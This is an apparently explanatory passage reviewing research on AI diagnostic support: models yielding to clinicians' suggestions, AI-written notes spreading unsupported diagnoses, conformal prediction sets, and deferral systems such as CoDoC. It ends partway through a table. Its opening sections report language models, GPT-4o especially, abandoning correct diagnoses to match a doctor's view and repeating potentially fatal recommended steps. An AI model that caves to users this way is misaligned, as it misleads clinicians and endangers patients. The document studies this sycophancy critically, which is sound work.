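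| Model | Gives up a wrong diagnosis | Gives up a right diagnosis | Correct if doctor is right in 20 | Correct if doctor is right in 50 | Correct if doctor is right in 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100.0% | 97.0% | 22 | 52 | 81 |
| GPT-5, no reasoning | 86.4% | 45.7% | 61 | 70 | 80 |
| GPT-5, extended reasoning | 26.3% | 6.2% | 80 | 60 | 40 |

GPT-4o's final answer does little more than repeat the doctor's opinion. Of the three models, the one that changes its answer least is the best for a doctor who is usually wrong when they disagree and the worst for one who is usually right. Resistance to pressure is therefore not good in itself, and a developer who reports only how often a model rejects bad arguments leaves out how often it accepts good ones.

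In 20 of the 21 settings, models gave up a correct diagnosis more often for a plausible alternative than for one that the case contradicted. But GPT-4o still switched 78.5% of the time when the suggested diagnosis was one that no expert would have listed.

### Admitting doubt

For three models, Lopez and colleagues placed a statement of doubt before the clinician's list, along the lines of "I am not confident in my reasoning". In another version, they left the list unchanged and told the model in its system prompt that the user was inexperienced and prone to errors. A third version combined the two.

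The statement of doubt eliminated the harm from the flawed list. GPT-5 without reasoning included the right diagnosis in 75.5% of its answers alone and 65.1% after the flawed list, and the statement of doubt closed that gap. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 67.3% to 73.0% with the statement, slightly above the 70.5% it reached alone. All three models still benefited from a good list. However, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash improved little or not at all at ranking the right diagnosis first.

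Doubt also made the models repeat less of the harmful advice, but mainly the mildly harmful steps. Across the three models and the three versions of the warning, the share of mildly harmful steps that appeared in more than half of the answers fell from 23.2% to 2.8%. For potentially fatal steps, that share was already low and fell only from 3.7% to 2.9%. GPT-5 repeated 40.7% of the potentially fatal steps at least once without a warning and between 37.0% and 51.9% with one, so one version may have led it to repeat more of them.

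The experiment compared stated doubt with no statement about certainty, so it can't show how the models respond to a doctor who says she is sure and is wrong. The nearest evidence comes from the arguments, some of which gave reasons while others only asserted the diagnosis. Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched away from a correct diagnosis 73.9% of the time after a bare assertion and 42.9% after a reasoned argument. GPT-5 without reasoning showed the opposite pattern, with 16.5% after a bare assertion and 45.7% after a reasoned argument. A doctor who states her view without giving reasons may therefore sway one model more, and another less, than if she had explained it.

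Lopez and colleagues recommend that software ask clinicians to flag their uncertainty and pass it on to the model, but their experiment added the same sentence of doubt to every list, good or bad. A voluntary flag works only if doctors doubt themselves on the cases they get wrong. The internists in Meyer's study were almost as confident on the hard cases, which they nearly always got wrong, as on the easy ones. Software that added the sentence to every message would be closer to the experiment and wouldn't depend on doctors knowing when they might be wrong.

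### Mistakes that enter the record

A doctor who accepts a diagnosis that a model has echoed may write it in the patient's notes, where the next model will read it. Models now write some of those notes, and they can misread what a clinician meant. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci, 2026) gives the example of a doctor who, only because the patient keeps asking, writes that a cancer's return is "unlikely". A model may take this to mean that the doctor is actively considering a recurrence.

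They tested what happens when an unsupported possibility of this kind gets into a record. They took 300 admissions from a database of real hospital records and chose diagnoses that did not appear in them. One model reworded a passage in a note, then added the diagnosis to a second copy as an unresolved possibility. Another model read each version of the record and wrote the discharge summary's section on the hospital stay. The two versions differed only in the added diagnosis, so any difference in how often it appeared in the summary came from that addition.

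The main model included the diagnosis in its summary in 24.6% of cases when the condition often accompanies the patient's main illness, and in 16.1% when it seldom does. Across five other models, the rates ranged from 5.8% to 31.2% for conditions that often accompany the main illness and from 2.5% to 23.9% for those that seldom do. The summaries nearly always kept the uncertain wording, and at most 0.6% stated the condition as confirmed. Standard measures of summary quality did not detect the change.

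A hedged diagnosis such as "possible pulmonary embolism" (a blood clot in the lung) can still send a patient for a scan, although keeping the hedge is better than dropping it. A clinician reviewed 24 pairs of summaries and judged that 14 of the added diagnoses were unsupported. Seven of those 14 reached the summary, and the clinician rated five of the seven as likely to prompt unnecessary tests or a change in treatment.

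Repeating a suspicion across notes can also make it look better supported than it is. Suppose the chance of an embolism is 5%, and a later reader finds "possible embolism" in three notes. If three doctors had each reached that suspicion separately, and each suspicion had a likelihood ratio of 3, the odds would rise from 1:19 to 27:19, a probability of 59%. If the second and third notes merely copied the first, the probability is 14%. If the first also had no basis, it is still 5%. Agarwal and colleagues inferred the same double counting in radiologists, but it is even harder to avoid here because the notes carry different dates and perhaps different signatures, and nothing marks two of them as copies.

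Copies of the original remark could also accumulate quickly. If each new summary has an independent 24.6% chance of picking it up, at least one of four summaries will contain it 68% of the time. Both the constant rate and the independence are guesses. Liu and colleagues tested only one round of reading and writing, and did not examine whether people or models treat repeated mentions as separate evidence.

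Their notes were also synthetic. The researchers planted the false possibilities in hospital records that predate language models, so the study can't show how often real documentation software creates them. They chose the diagnoses by billing code, which explains why the clinician judged that ten of the 24 were not real examples of the problem. The rate for related conditions also depended on the length of the planted text, falling from 24.6% to 10.2% when a different model wrote shorter insertions. The researchers tested only models they could run on their own computers, and the largest commercial models may do better.

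### Asking the model first

One safeguard is to get the model's answer before telling it what the doctor thinks. Lopez and colleagues recommend this for models whose answers are easily swayed. They did not test this workflow, but their "alone" condition shows what the doctor would see before sharing her view. Using GPT-5 without reasoning, a doctor who had missed the diagnosis would have a 75.5% chance of finding it on the model's list, compared with 65.1% if she had shared her own list first.

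A clinician who asks GPT-4o for an answer before giving her own opinion protects only its first answer from her influence. If she then disputes that answer, the model will probably change it to match her view, and she may mistake this for confirmation. She would do better to keep the first answer on screen and treat any later agreement as very weak evidence. Asking first doesn't help if her opinion is already in the notes given to the model, or if she has left the crucial symptom out of her summary. Seeing the model's answer first may also lead her to follow it when it is wrong.

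Another remedy is to ask the same question many times and keep only the recommendations that appear in more than half of the answers. With 20 runs per case, this reduced the share of potentially fatal steps that got through from 32.1% to 5.3% on average, while keeping 73.1% of the expert's helpful steps. A doctor would see a smaller reduction, because the 32.1% counts every step that appeared even once in 20 answers. The vote can also make a harmful step more likely to get through if the model repeats it often. A step that appears in 70% of a model's answers will pass a 20-answer vote about 95% of the time, compared with only about 2% for a step that appears in 30%. For GPT-4o, 29.6% of the potentially fatal steps still got through.

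Everett and colleagues had physicians work in the model-first order, but on written cases, not with patients. Lopez and colleagues tested the statements of doubt and the majority vote only in simulations, with prepared lists that were probably shorter and tidier than what doctors would type. They also proposed retraining models to form their own hypotheses but did not try it. A hospital could also label each AI-written passage in the record with its source, or remove old AI summaries before a model reads the notes. Liu and colleagues offer some indirect support for removal. When AI summaries made up half of a record, the next model's summary was rated about half a point less accurate, on a five-point scale, than when copied human notes filled the same space. Rewording the human notes with AI had no such effect, so the problem was the content of the AI summaries, not the fact that AI wrote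 them.

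## Showing clinicians how uncertain the model is

In an interview for *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, a radiologist complained that "the software will never say that it doesn't know". Physicians in the study worried that always giving an answer makes a system look more certain than it should. Most models can provide some measure of their uncertainty, but designers have to decide how to display it, and few experiments have tested whether clinicians use it well.

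### Five forms of display

Suppose a radiologist is looking at a shadow on a chest X-ray. The model gives pneumonia a probability of 55%, lung cancer 30%, an old scar 10% and tuberculosis 5%. The software could display the model's uncertainty in at least five ways.

| Display | What it needs from the model | What it needs from the reader |
|---|---|---|
| Probability: "pneumonia, 55%" | Calibrated probabilities | She combines the number with her own estimate and allows for shared evidence |
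| Verbal hedge: "probably pneumonia" | Calibrated probabilities and a fixed rule for turning them into words | She knows roughly which number the word stands for |
| Range: "pneumonia, 40% to 70%" | An estimate of how far the probability itself could be off | She knows what the range covers and what to do if it includes her threshold for treatment |
| Warning: "unlike the training films" | A measure of how unusual the film is | She sets the prediction aside and relies on her own reading |
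| Prediction set: "pneumonia or lung cancer" | Its probabilities for past cases with known answers | She chooses from the list, or decides that the answer isn't on it |

Ranges are probably easiest to use for measurements. If a pathologist needs to know whether a sample has at least 25% tumour cells, an estimate of "20% to 40%" shows her that the sample could be above or below that threshold, while "30%" alone suggests that it is above.

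A probability alone doesn't show why the model is uncertain. *Before the Clinic* (2025) recommends that the clinician investigate further if the uncertainty is aleatoric (the patient's case is ambiguous), and that the model give no prediction if it is epistemic (the model's limits are the cause). A model trained only on adults might give a probability of 55% for a child's X-ray for either reason. It might also give 99%, and then only a separate check for unusual X-rays would warn the radiologist.

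### How to build a prediction set

Conformal prediction works with any trained model and builds prediction sets that contain the right answer with a frequency the designer chooses. A hospital might, for example, accept that 10% of the sets will omit the right diagnosis.

The hospital first collects 99 films that have known diagnoses and were not used to train the model. Each film's score is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the correct diagnosis, so a probability of 80% gives a score of 0.20. A high score means the model gave the correct diagnosis a low probability.

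The hospital then sorts the 99 scores from smallest to largest and uses one of them as a threshold. Its position in the list is

(99 + 1) × (1 − 0.10) = 90

Suppose the 90th smallest score is 0.75. For each new film, the software scores each candidate diagnosis as one minus its probability and keeps those that score 0.75 or less. Pneumonia scores 0.45 and lung cancer 0.70, so both go into the set. The scar scores 0.90 and tuberculosis 0.95, so the software leaves them out.

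This works because, if the new patient resembles the 99 earlier ones, the score of her correct diagnosis is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 100 scores. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case her set includes the correct diagnosis. This holds even if the model is inaccurate or poorly calibrated, but a poor model gives many correct diagnoses a low probability, which raises the threshold and makes the sets larger.

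A longer set is therefore a sign that the model is less certain, but an empty set can also mean the model is uncertain. If the model gave five diagnoses 20% each, none would reach the 25% needed here, and the set would be empty. For a yes-or-no question, such as whether a sample contains cancer, *Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction* lists the possible sets: "yes", "no", both or neither. Clinicians need to know that an empty set doesn't mean "no disease".

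The contents of a set can also suggest what to do next. In an example from *Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness* (2026), the set for a breast cancer patient contained "indeterminate" and two subtypes that differ in HER2, a protein that affects the choice of treatment. This shows that the patient needs another HER2 test before treatment. Across the study's tasks with more than two possible answers, the set contained the right answer in 79.7% of the cases where the model's top choice was wrong. That figure would have been higher with longer sets, and it doesn't show that a clinician would have picked the right answer.

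A set also hides how likely each label is, so the radiologist can't see that the model gave pneumonia almost twice the probability of cancer. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues that there is a clear theory of how to use a calibrated probability, but no well-defined best way for a person to use such a set. A set may also differ from the list an expert would write. In *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification*, the sets exactly matched the experts' own sets of labels only about a third of the time.

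### What the guarantee covers

The 90% is an average over cases and is not guaranteed for each patient or group of patients. Suppose 900 of 1,000 patients have common conditions and 100 have a rare cancer. If the sets include the right diagnosis for 95% of the first group (855 patients) and 45% of the second (45 patients), they include it for 900 patients, or 90% overall. Yet 55 of the 100 cancer patients get a set that omits cancer. The average also includes empty sets, which never contain the right answer. Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, warn that the guarantee may also fail among cases with large sets, which are the difficult ones for the model.

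The guarantee is also an average over all the sets of calibration films the hospital might have collected. With 99 films, the true coverage will usually be between about 83% and 95%. With nine films, the formula selects the largest score. The guarantee still holds on average, but about one hospital in seven would have coverage below 80%. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) warns that clinicians who hear that the guarantee holds for any number of calibration cases may use far too few.

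A hospital can calibrate separately for a dangerous disease if it has enough cases. To show with 95% confidence that the sets omit the disease less than 1% of the time, it would need 299 patients with the disease and no omissions. For a 5% limit, it would need 59 patients, also with no omissions. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026) tried to certify limits on severe errors in three kinds of medical imaging. It certified an overall limit of 5% for COVID-19 and skin images, but could not certify 1% for any of the three because, after correcting for the number of claims tested, there were too few severe cases to support that limit even with no errors.

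### What clinicians have done with displayed uncertainty

In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians assessed a model's outlines of diseased areas on MRI scans, with and without a display of the model's uncertainty. With the display, their average trust in the outlines rose from 3.2 to 3.8 on a five-point scale, and their rating of the outlines' quality rose from 3.4 to 3.7. They also spent less time on each scan, 39 seconds instead of 45.

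The paper treats these as benefits, but they could also be a warning sign. A good display should raise trust in correct outlines and lower it in wrong ones, and an average trust rating can't show whether that happened. Trust rose sharply, from 2.8 to 3.7, among resident physicians, who are still in training. If they spent less time checking because the display made the software seem more trustworthy, they may have missed more errors, and neither ratings nor review times can show whether they did.

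*Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026) measures over-reliance more directly. Five medical experts saw images of blood cells with a model's classification and an uncertainty score. They agreed with the model in 12 of the 30 responses where it was wrong. The researchers had deliberately included wrong classifications with low uncertainty scores, which would have falsely reassured the experts. But the experts saw the score every time, so it's unclear whether they would have accepted more or fewer errors without it.

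The best clinical result for a list of possible diagnoses comes from a 2021 study of a Google tool that lists possible skin conditions, cited by Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*. Physicians and nurses who used the tool improved their diagnoses in one of every eight to ten cases. This is the effect of the whole tool, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from listing several conditions instead of one. Some developers of conformal systems haven't yet tested them with clinicians. *Risk-Sensitive Conformal Prediction for Catheter Placement Detection in Chest X-rays* (2025), for example, leaves a study with radiologists to future work.

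### Larger experiments with lay people

Most of the stronger evidence comes from studies of people recruited online. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 people to predict from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. After 20 practice cases, each participant made 40 predictions, then chose between their own answer and the AI's. Half also saw how often the AI was right on similar people, in the form "correct 8 times out of 10".

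Participants who saw this number used it sensibly, choosing the AI's answer more often when its confidence was above 80%. Those who didn't see it trusted the AI about equally at every confidence level. Yet seeing the number didn't make the final answers more accurate. One reason is that when the AI was confident, participants usually agreed with it already. Even when the AI was very unsure, its answers were more accurate on average than theirs, as they were at every other level of confidence. Overall, participants got 65% right and the AI got 75%.

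Half of the participants knew that they had a useful fact the AI lacked, the person's marital status, but this made no clear difference. Each combination of conditions had only nine people, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect. Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis also found no significant average benefit from showing confidence.

Cresswell and colleagues had more success with prediction sets. They recruited 450 people for three tasks: naming objects photographed from odd angles and shown for a fifth of a second, identifying the emotion in a Reddit comment, and classifying names in sentences from Wikipedia. Some participants had no help, some always saw three suggestions, and some saw a conformal set with almost the same coverage. Those with conformal sets were the most accurate on all three tasks. On the emotion task, they got 59.1% right, compared with 55.4% for those who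 always saw three suggestions.

Shorter sets helped more. When the researchers used a less efficient method on the emotion task, the average set grew from 2.49 to 2.77 answers and accuracy fell to 56.9%. The benefit was greatest when the set contained only one answer, which is just a confident recommendation. No group saw the model's single best answer with a probability, so the sets may be no better than that simpler display.

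On the object task, people with conformal sets did better than both the model and the people without help. On the other two tasks, they did worse than the model's top answer alone. The model was right on 67.2% of the comments, so participants would have gained about eight points by copying its answers. The sets also tended to lower accuracy on kinds of object the model recognised poorly, such as bandages and batteries.

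These two experiments suggest that showing uncertainty helps when it gives people answers they would have missed, and does little when it only makes them rely on their own judgement in cases they also find hard. Compared with the people predicting incomes, radiologists may have more knowledge that the AI lacks, but the AI's uncertain predictions still misled the radiologists Agarwal and colleagues studied.

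### Restricting the choice to the set

If people are bad at deciding when to answer outside the prediction set, a designer can require them to choose from it. *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) tested this with 2,751 people, who sorted blurred and distorted pictures into 16 categories. In the strict version, they had to choose from the set, while in the lenient version they could also pick "Other" and give any answer. People working alone were right 76.0% of the time, and the model was right 84.8% of the time.

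The strict version gave better results than the lenient one at every competitive setting of the error allowance, so the option to leave the set must have done more harm than good. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier systems of this kind achieved synergy. It extends the idea to a series of decisions, using a game about containing wildfires played by 1,600 people.

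Under the strict rule, however, a person who knows the right answer can't give it if the set omits it. Straitouri and colleagues call it counterfactual harm when someone who would have been right alone is wrong with the system. If a radiologist reads 1,000 films and the set contains the right diagnosis for 900 of them, the radiologist will get the other 100 wrong, including any they would have diagnosed correctly alone.

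| | Films | Right alone | Right when restricted to the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set contains the right diagnosis | 900 | 720 | 810 |
| Set omits the right diagnosis | 100 | 40 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 760 | 810 |

Her accuracy rises from 76% to 81%, but 40 patients who would have had a correct diagnosis now get a wrong one. The rate of counterfactual harm is at least 4%.

The harm is exactly 4% if removing wrong options never makes her miss a right answer she would have found on the full list. Nobody can verify this, because she can't read the same film for the first time with both the full list and the shorter one. Researchers can test a weaker assumption, that a shorter list containing the right answer makes people more accurate on average. Under that assumption, she could lose some right answers among the 900 films, but no more than she gains there. She can gain at most 180, the number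 she gets wrong alone, so the harm could be as high as (40 + 180)/1,000, or 22%.

Either calculation needs only the radiologist's unaided answers, so a hospital can estimate the harm before it exposes any patient to the system. Straitouri and colleagues also give a method to keep the harm below a chosen limit. On the distorted pictures, they found some harm whenever the sets left anything out, and the harm at the most accurate settings exceeded a limit of 1%. They counted all errors as equally bad.

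I doubt that hospitals could use the strict version for diagnosis, however well it scores. Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, the person in charge should be able to disregard the output, and a radiologist is unlikely to sign a report she believes is wrong. *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) offers a less strict design, in which the person lists the most likely diagnoses and the AI then refines that list. On synthetic patient records, the refined lists could be shorter than the person's own and contain the right diagnosis more often.

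### When a calibrated probability misleads

In some earlier experiments, people made better decisions with uncalibrated probabilities than with calibrated ones. To explain this, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, assume that a sensible person who treats a patient when the model gives a probability of 40% will also treat her, all else equal, when it gives 60%. But this can be the wrong policy when the model is calibrated.

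A hypothetical model gives 100 patients a 40% chance of a disease and another 100 a 60% chance. In the first group 40 patients have the disease, and in the second 60 do, so the model is perfectly calibrated. The table divides these patients by what a radiologist thought before she saw the model's number.

| Radiologist's own view | Have the disease when the model gives 40% | Have the disease when the model gives 60% |
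|---|---|---|
| Suspects the disease | 32 of 40 (80%) | 56 of 80 (70%) |
| Doubts it | 8 of 60 (13%) | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| All patients | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 |

Among patients she already suspects, the disease is more common when the model's number is lower. This could happen if her suspicion at 60% mostly comes from the same shadow that the model detected, while at 40% it comes from information the model doesn't have, such as the patient's history. If treatment is worthwhile above 75%, she should treat the patients she suspects when the model gives 40%, but not when it gives 60%. She would be unlikely to discover this rule, and would probably think it absurd if told about it.

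Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call their remedy human alignment. Patients are sorted into groups by the radiologist's confidence and the model's. For any two groups, if neither confidence is lower in the second than in the first, the disease must be at least as common in the second. The top row of the table violates this condition. The researchers prove that when the condition holds, some policy of trusting higher numbers more is the best possible, and that when violations are small, some such policy is close to the best.

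A developer can meet the condition by calibrating the model separately for each level of the clinician's confidence. The radiologist would first record whether she suspects the disease. If she does, the system would display 80% where it used to display 40%, and 70% where it used to display 60%. The new number already includes her opinion, so she shouldn't add her suspicion to it again. The method needs enough past cases at each level of confidence, and she has to report her view honestly before she sees the number.

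The evidence that alignment improves decisions is thin. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez reanalysed 15,063 predictions by 471 people on four tasks. In all four, people raised their estimates as the AI's confidence rose, even where this was wrong. The AI's confidence was almost fully aligned with theirs on only one task, recognising US cities from photographs, and that was also the only task on which people with the AI did better than the AI alone. On dating paintings, people with the AI had an AUC of 82.0%, compared with 86.7% for the AI alone. But the tasks differed in many other ways, and the researchers advise caution because they did not vary alignment within a single task.

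The best display may also depend on its purpose. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) showed novices the predictions of an AI that was right about 94% of the time, with its probabilities displayed in one of three ways, and later tested them without it. Novices did not necessarily learn the most about judging their own confidence from the best-calibrated display. A hospital training junior doctors might therefore want a different display from one that only wants its current images read correctly.

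### Why people ignore frequent doubt

A designer also has to choose how often the software warns that the model may be wrong. Suppose a model is wrong on 50 of 1,000 films. A sensitive warning flags 200 films, including 35 of the errors, while a stricter one flags 40 films, including 16 of the errors. With the sensitive warning, 165 of the 200 alerts are false alarms, so a radiologist could reasonably conclude that most of them aren't worth investigating.

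If she follows up every strict warning, she has a chance to correct 16 errors. She has a chance to correct fewer than that if she follows up less than 46% of the sensitive warnings, picking them more or less at random. She may also search the films without a warning less carefully, as the breast-screening readers did when the AI had marked nothing. The sensitive warning leaves 15 errors unmarked and the strict one leaves 34.

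Long prediction sets and constant hedging probably fail in a similar way. A tool that writes "possibly" in every report gives clinicians no reason to check one patient more carefully than another. None of these experiments followed people through months of routine use, when they would start to tire of the warnings. A hospital could measure this fatigue by recording how often clinicians act on a warning and how often that leads them to correct an error. Warnings that suggest a specific action, such as another HER2 test, may hold clinicians' attention longer than a general statement that the model is unsure.

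## Deciding which cases go to the clinician and which to the model

A deferral rule determines which cases the radiologist reads, whereas a warning on the screen leaves her to decide what to do about it. To assign cases well, the system needs to estimate how likely she is to be right on each one, as well as how likely the model is.

### The rule, with three patients

The system should pass a case to the clinician when

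her chance of being right − cost of her time > the model's chance of being right

A cost of 2 percentage points means the hospital would accept two more errors to save 100 readings. Pugnana and colleagues applied the same rule to single findings, but here it covers the whole diagnosis.

| Patient | Model | Radiologist | Radiologist, less 2 points | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear film | 98% | 96% | 94% | Model |
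| Chest altered by surgery | 70% | 88% | 86% | Radiologist |
| Possible shadow behind the heart | 60% | 61% | 59% | Model |

The third patient stays with the model even though its prediction is uncertain, because the radiologist's one-point advantage is too small to justify her time. This patient needs a CT scan, but the rule can only choose between the radiologist and the model.

Selective prediction, an older approach, relies only on the model's confidence and would have sent the third patient to the radiologist. It is simpler because it needs no estimate of her accuracy, but it uses her time on films where she can add almost nothing.

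### Learning from past decisions

The idea of training a system to defer goes back to *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017), which aimed to make automated decisions fairer and more accurate. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) showed how to train such a system using only samples of an expert's decisions. For each past case, the system gets the image, the correct answer and the expert's answer. From these it learns a classifier, which makes the diagnosis, and a "rejector", which selects the cases that go to the expert.

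*Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) sets out the usual formulation, in which deferring is one extra answer the system can give. A wrong diagnosis costs the system 1. Deferring costs it

α × (1 if the expert was wrong, 0 if she was right) + β

where β is the cost of consulting her. With α = 1 and β = 0.02, deferring the patient who had surgery costs 0.12 + 0.02 = 0.14 on average, while answering costs 0.30. For the patient with the possible shadow, deferring costs 0.41 and answering 0.40. A system that minimises this cost therefore follows the rule above. Nobody has to tell it that she is right on 88% of films like the second patient's, because it can learn from her record which kinds of film she reads well.

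Standard training methods can't minimise this loss directly because it jumps between values instead of changing smoothly. Mozannar and Sontag replaced it with a smooth loss that leads to the same best rule with enough data.

This formulation treats the expert as fixed, but a hospital's rota changes daily. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) belongs to a recent line of work that drops this assumption. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) cites a 2025 method for two related problems, missing expert annotations and the distribution of work among experts. Both arise in any large department. In a department with 30 radiologists, for example, only one or two will have read a given old film, and a rule that always chose the best reader would send that person every case.

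### CoDoC

Training the model and the deferral rule together is rarely possible with a purchased product, because regulators approve diagnostic software in a fixed form. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues therefore built CoDoC, a separate program that works with an existing model. They described it in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (2022), a version of which appeared in *Nature Medicine* in 2023.

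CoDoC takes only the model's confidence score as input, not the image, and learns which scores should send a case to a clinician. Training it requires a set of past cases with the model's score, the clinician's decision and the true result, such as from a biopsy.

Suppose a hospital has records for 10,000 women, 100 of them with cancer. Ten women with cancer and 400 without it score just below the threshold at which the model would recall them for more tests, so the model clears them all. Radiologists had recalled 6 of the 10 and 20 of the 400. CoDoC defers these cases to radiologists because doing so would raise sensitivity by 6 points and lower specificity by 0.2 points.

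Among the women with the lowest scores, 2 have cancer and 8,000 do not. Radiologists had recalled 1 of the 2 and 240 of the 8,000. Deferring these cases to radiologists would raise sensitivity by 1 percentage point and lower specificity by 2.4. If the hospital gives the two measures equal weight, the model should keep these cases. If it gives sensitivity more than about 71% of the weight, they should go to a radiologist.

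With so few cancers at any one score, a single unusual case can shift the boundaries, so CoDoC smooths its estimates across neighbouring scores. In the largest datasets, smoothing performed almost the same as searching for the best cutoffs, but it did better on new cases when there was little data to learn from.

The main test used mammograms from 25,856 women in England, 414 of whom had a cancer confirmed by biopsy within 39 months. In England, two people read each mammogram, and a third sometimes arbitrates.

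| Arrangement | Sensitivity | Specificity | Human readings per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double reading | 67.6% | 96.1% | 2.1 |
| Model alone | 64.9% | 93.9% | 0 |
| CoDoC, deferring to double reading | 68.3% | 96.9% | 0.7 |
| CoDoC, deferring to one reader | 64.4% | 96.5% | 0.15 |

The third row is impressive, since it matches double reading on cancers and produces fewer false alarms with a third of the readings. (The abstract reports 25% fewer false positives, though these specificities imply closer to 20%.)

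Dvijotham and colleagues also describe the last row as more accurate than double reading. This is harder to accept, because its sensitivity is 3.2 points lower, which means missing about 13 more of the 414 cancers. The researchers count a loss of up to 5 points as "non-inferior". In exchange, about 100 fewer healthy women would be recalled, so this arrangement is worse than double reading if missing one cancer is worse than recalling about eight healthy women.

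In the United States, where one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, CoDoC was tested with another developer's model. It kept the radiologists' sensitivity of 96.7%, raised specificity from 84.5% to 90.9% and halved the number of readings. But this test included only about 30 women with cancer.

The tuberculosis data came from 23,954 people screened in Dhaka, Bangladesh. Five commercial products and a group of radiologists had judged from chest X-rays who needed a genetic test of their sputum. For three of the products, CoDoC raised specificity by 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points without a meaningful loss of sensitivity, and a radiologist had to read about a quarter to a third of the X-rays.

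CoDoC didn't help with the two best products. The researchers checked whether a better rule might have helped by allowing up to ten separate score ranges for deferral and fitting them directly to the test cases, which would normally be improper. Even then, deferral gained almost nothing. A hospital could run the same check on its own records before paying for a deferral system.

All these results are retrospective. The researchers used decisions that radiologists had made years earlier and assumed the radiologists would have decided the same way if CoDoC had referred the cases to them. Google DeepMind (2023) called the medical settings "hypothetical" when it announced the work.

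A later system for grading liver scarring on CT scans follows the same approach. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* reports that the system reduced the need for a radiologist's assessment by 73.7% to 92.0%. The model was better at early scarring and the radiologists at cirrhosis, the most advanced stage, a difference a deferral rule can use.

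### Where the estimate of the human goes wrong

A clinician's record is often too short to show whether the clinician or the model is more accurate. If a radiologist read 34 of 40 similar films correctly, her observed accuracy is 85%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 71% to 93%. If the model is right on 80% of such films, her record isn't enough to decide which of them should read the next one. The record is even shorter for cancers. At five cancers per 1,000 women, someone who reads 5,000 screening mammograms a year will see about 25, and only some of those will have scores that leave the choice between clinician and model in doubt.

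Pooling the records of a whole department gives more data but hides the differences between its members. Suppose radiologists as a group are right on 85% of some type of film and the model is right on 80%. A rule based on the pooled records will send those films to the radiologist on duty, even if that radiologist is right on only 75%. Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC on readers whose decisions it had not learned from. It improved sensitivity, specificity or both for every reader, with average gains of 5.4 points in sensitivity and 0.9 in specificity, so pooling may be good enough in a screening programme with well-trained readers.

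An incorrect reference standard can reverse the rule for assigning cases. Suppose a radiologist and a model disagree about whether a disease is present on 100 films, and the radiologist is right on 55 of them. If the recorded answer is wrong on 15 of those 55 and right on all the other films, the model will appear to be right on 60 and the radiologist on only 40. This could easily happen if the recorded answers come from the same kind of expert opinion that the model learned to imitate, since experts often disagree.

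Even a laboratory test can be wrong. The genetic test in the Dhaka study is an accepted standard for tuberculosis, but a full sputum culture is better. Dvijotham and colleagues argue that this introduced no bias because they used the same test to score the software and the radiologists. That is true only if the test's errors affect both scores equally. If radiologists are better than the software at spotting infections that the test misses, the study counts those correct calls as errors.

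Once a deferral system is in use, the hospital also stops recording how radiologists read the films assigned to the model, so it cannot learn whether they have become better than the model on those films. To find out, it would have to keep sending radiologists a random sample of them.

### What people do with deferred cases

Deferral may cause the largest gap between a clinician's record and her future performance. She made her past decisions on a normal mix of films, without being told that a model had deferred any of them to her.

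Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, studied deferral to people using photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti, many of which contain no animal. Their system classified the photographs it was sure about and deferred the rest, about 1% of the total. They estimated that this would reduce the human work on a month's photographs from about 302 hours to 3.

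They then showed 80 deferred photographs to 198 people recruited online, who had to say whether an animal was present. Each person saw some photographs with no message, some with a note that the model had deferred, some with the model's prediction, and some with both.

People were right 58.4% of the time with no message and 61.9% of the time when told only that the model had deferred. The researchers think the message may have made people concentrate harder, but they didn't record how long people spent on each photograph.

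Showing the prediction lowered accuracy from 60.2% to 57.8% on average. Shown by itself, a correct prediction raised accuracy by 5.1 points compared with no message, and a wrong one lowered it by 8.7 points. People were already more likely to agree with the model when it was right, so its correct predictions had fewer wrong answers to correct. A system that defers because its prediction is unreliable should probably hide that prediction.

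These accuracies are also far below the 96% that individual volunteers achieved on the full collection of photographs. Part of the gap arises because the researchers chose the 80 photographs so that the model was wrong on half of them. Still, a developer who used people's overall accuracy to predict their accuracy on deferred cases would have greatly overestimated it. A radiologist who gets only difficult films might also tire sooner or start to expect cancer more often.

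Bondi and colleagues doubt their specific results will hold for other tasks, and a medical experiment supports their caution. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked 259 hospital clinicians to treat patients in written cases. Each patient could have any combination of the three causes of respiratory failure used in the team's 2023 trial. Everyone first treated three patients without a model. For the next six, one group saw all the model's predictions, while the other saw a message that the model "defers to you" in place of every wrong prediction and a few right ones. The table covers only the conditions for which the system would withhold its prediction.

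| | No model | Prediction shown | Told that the model defers |
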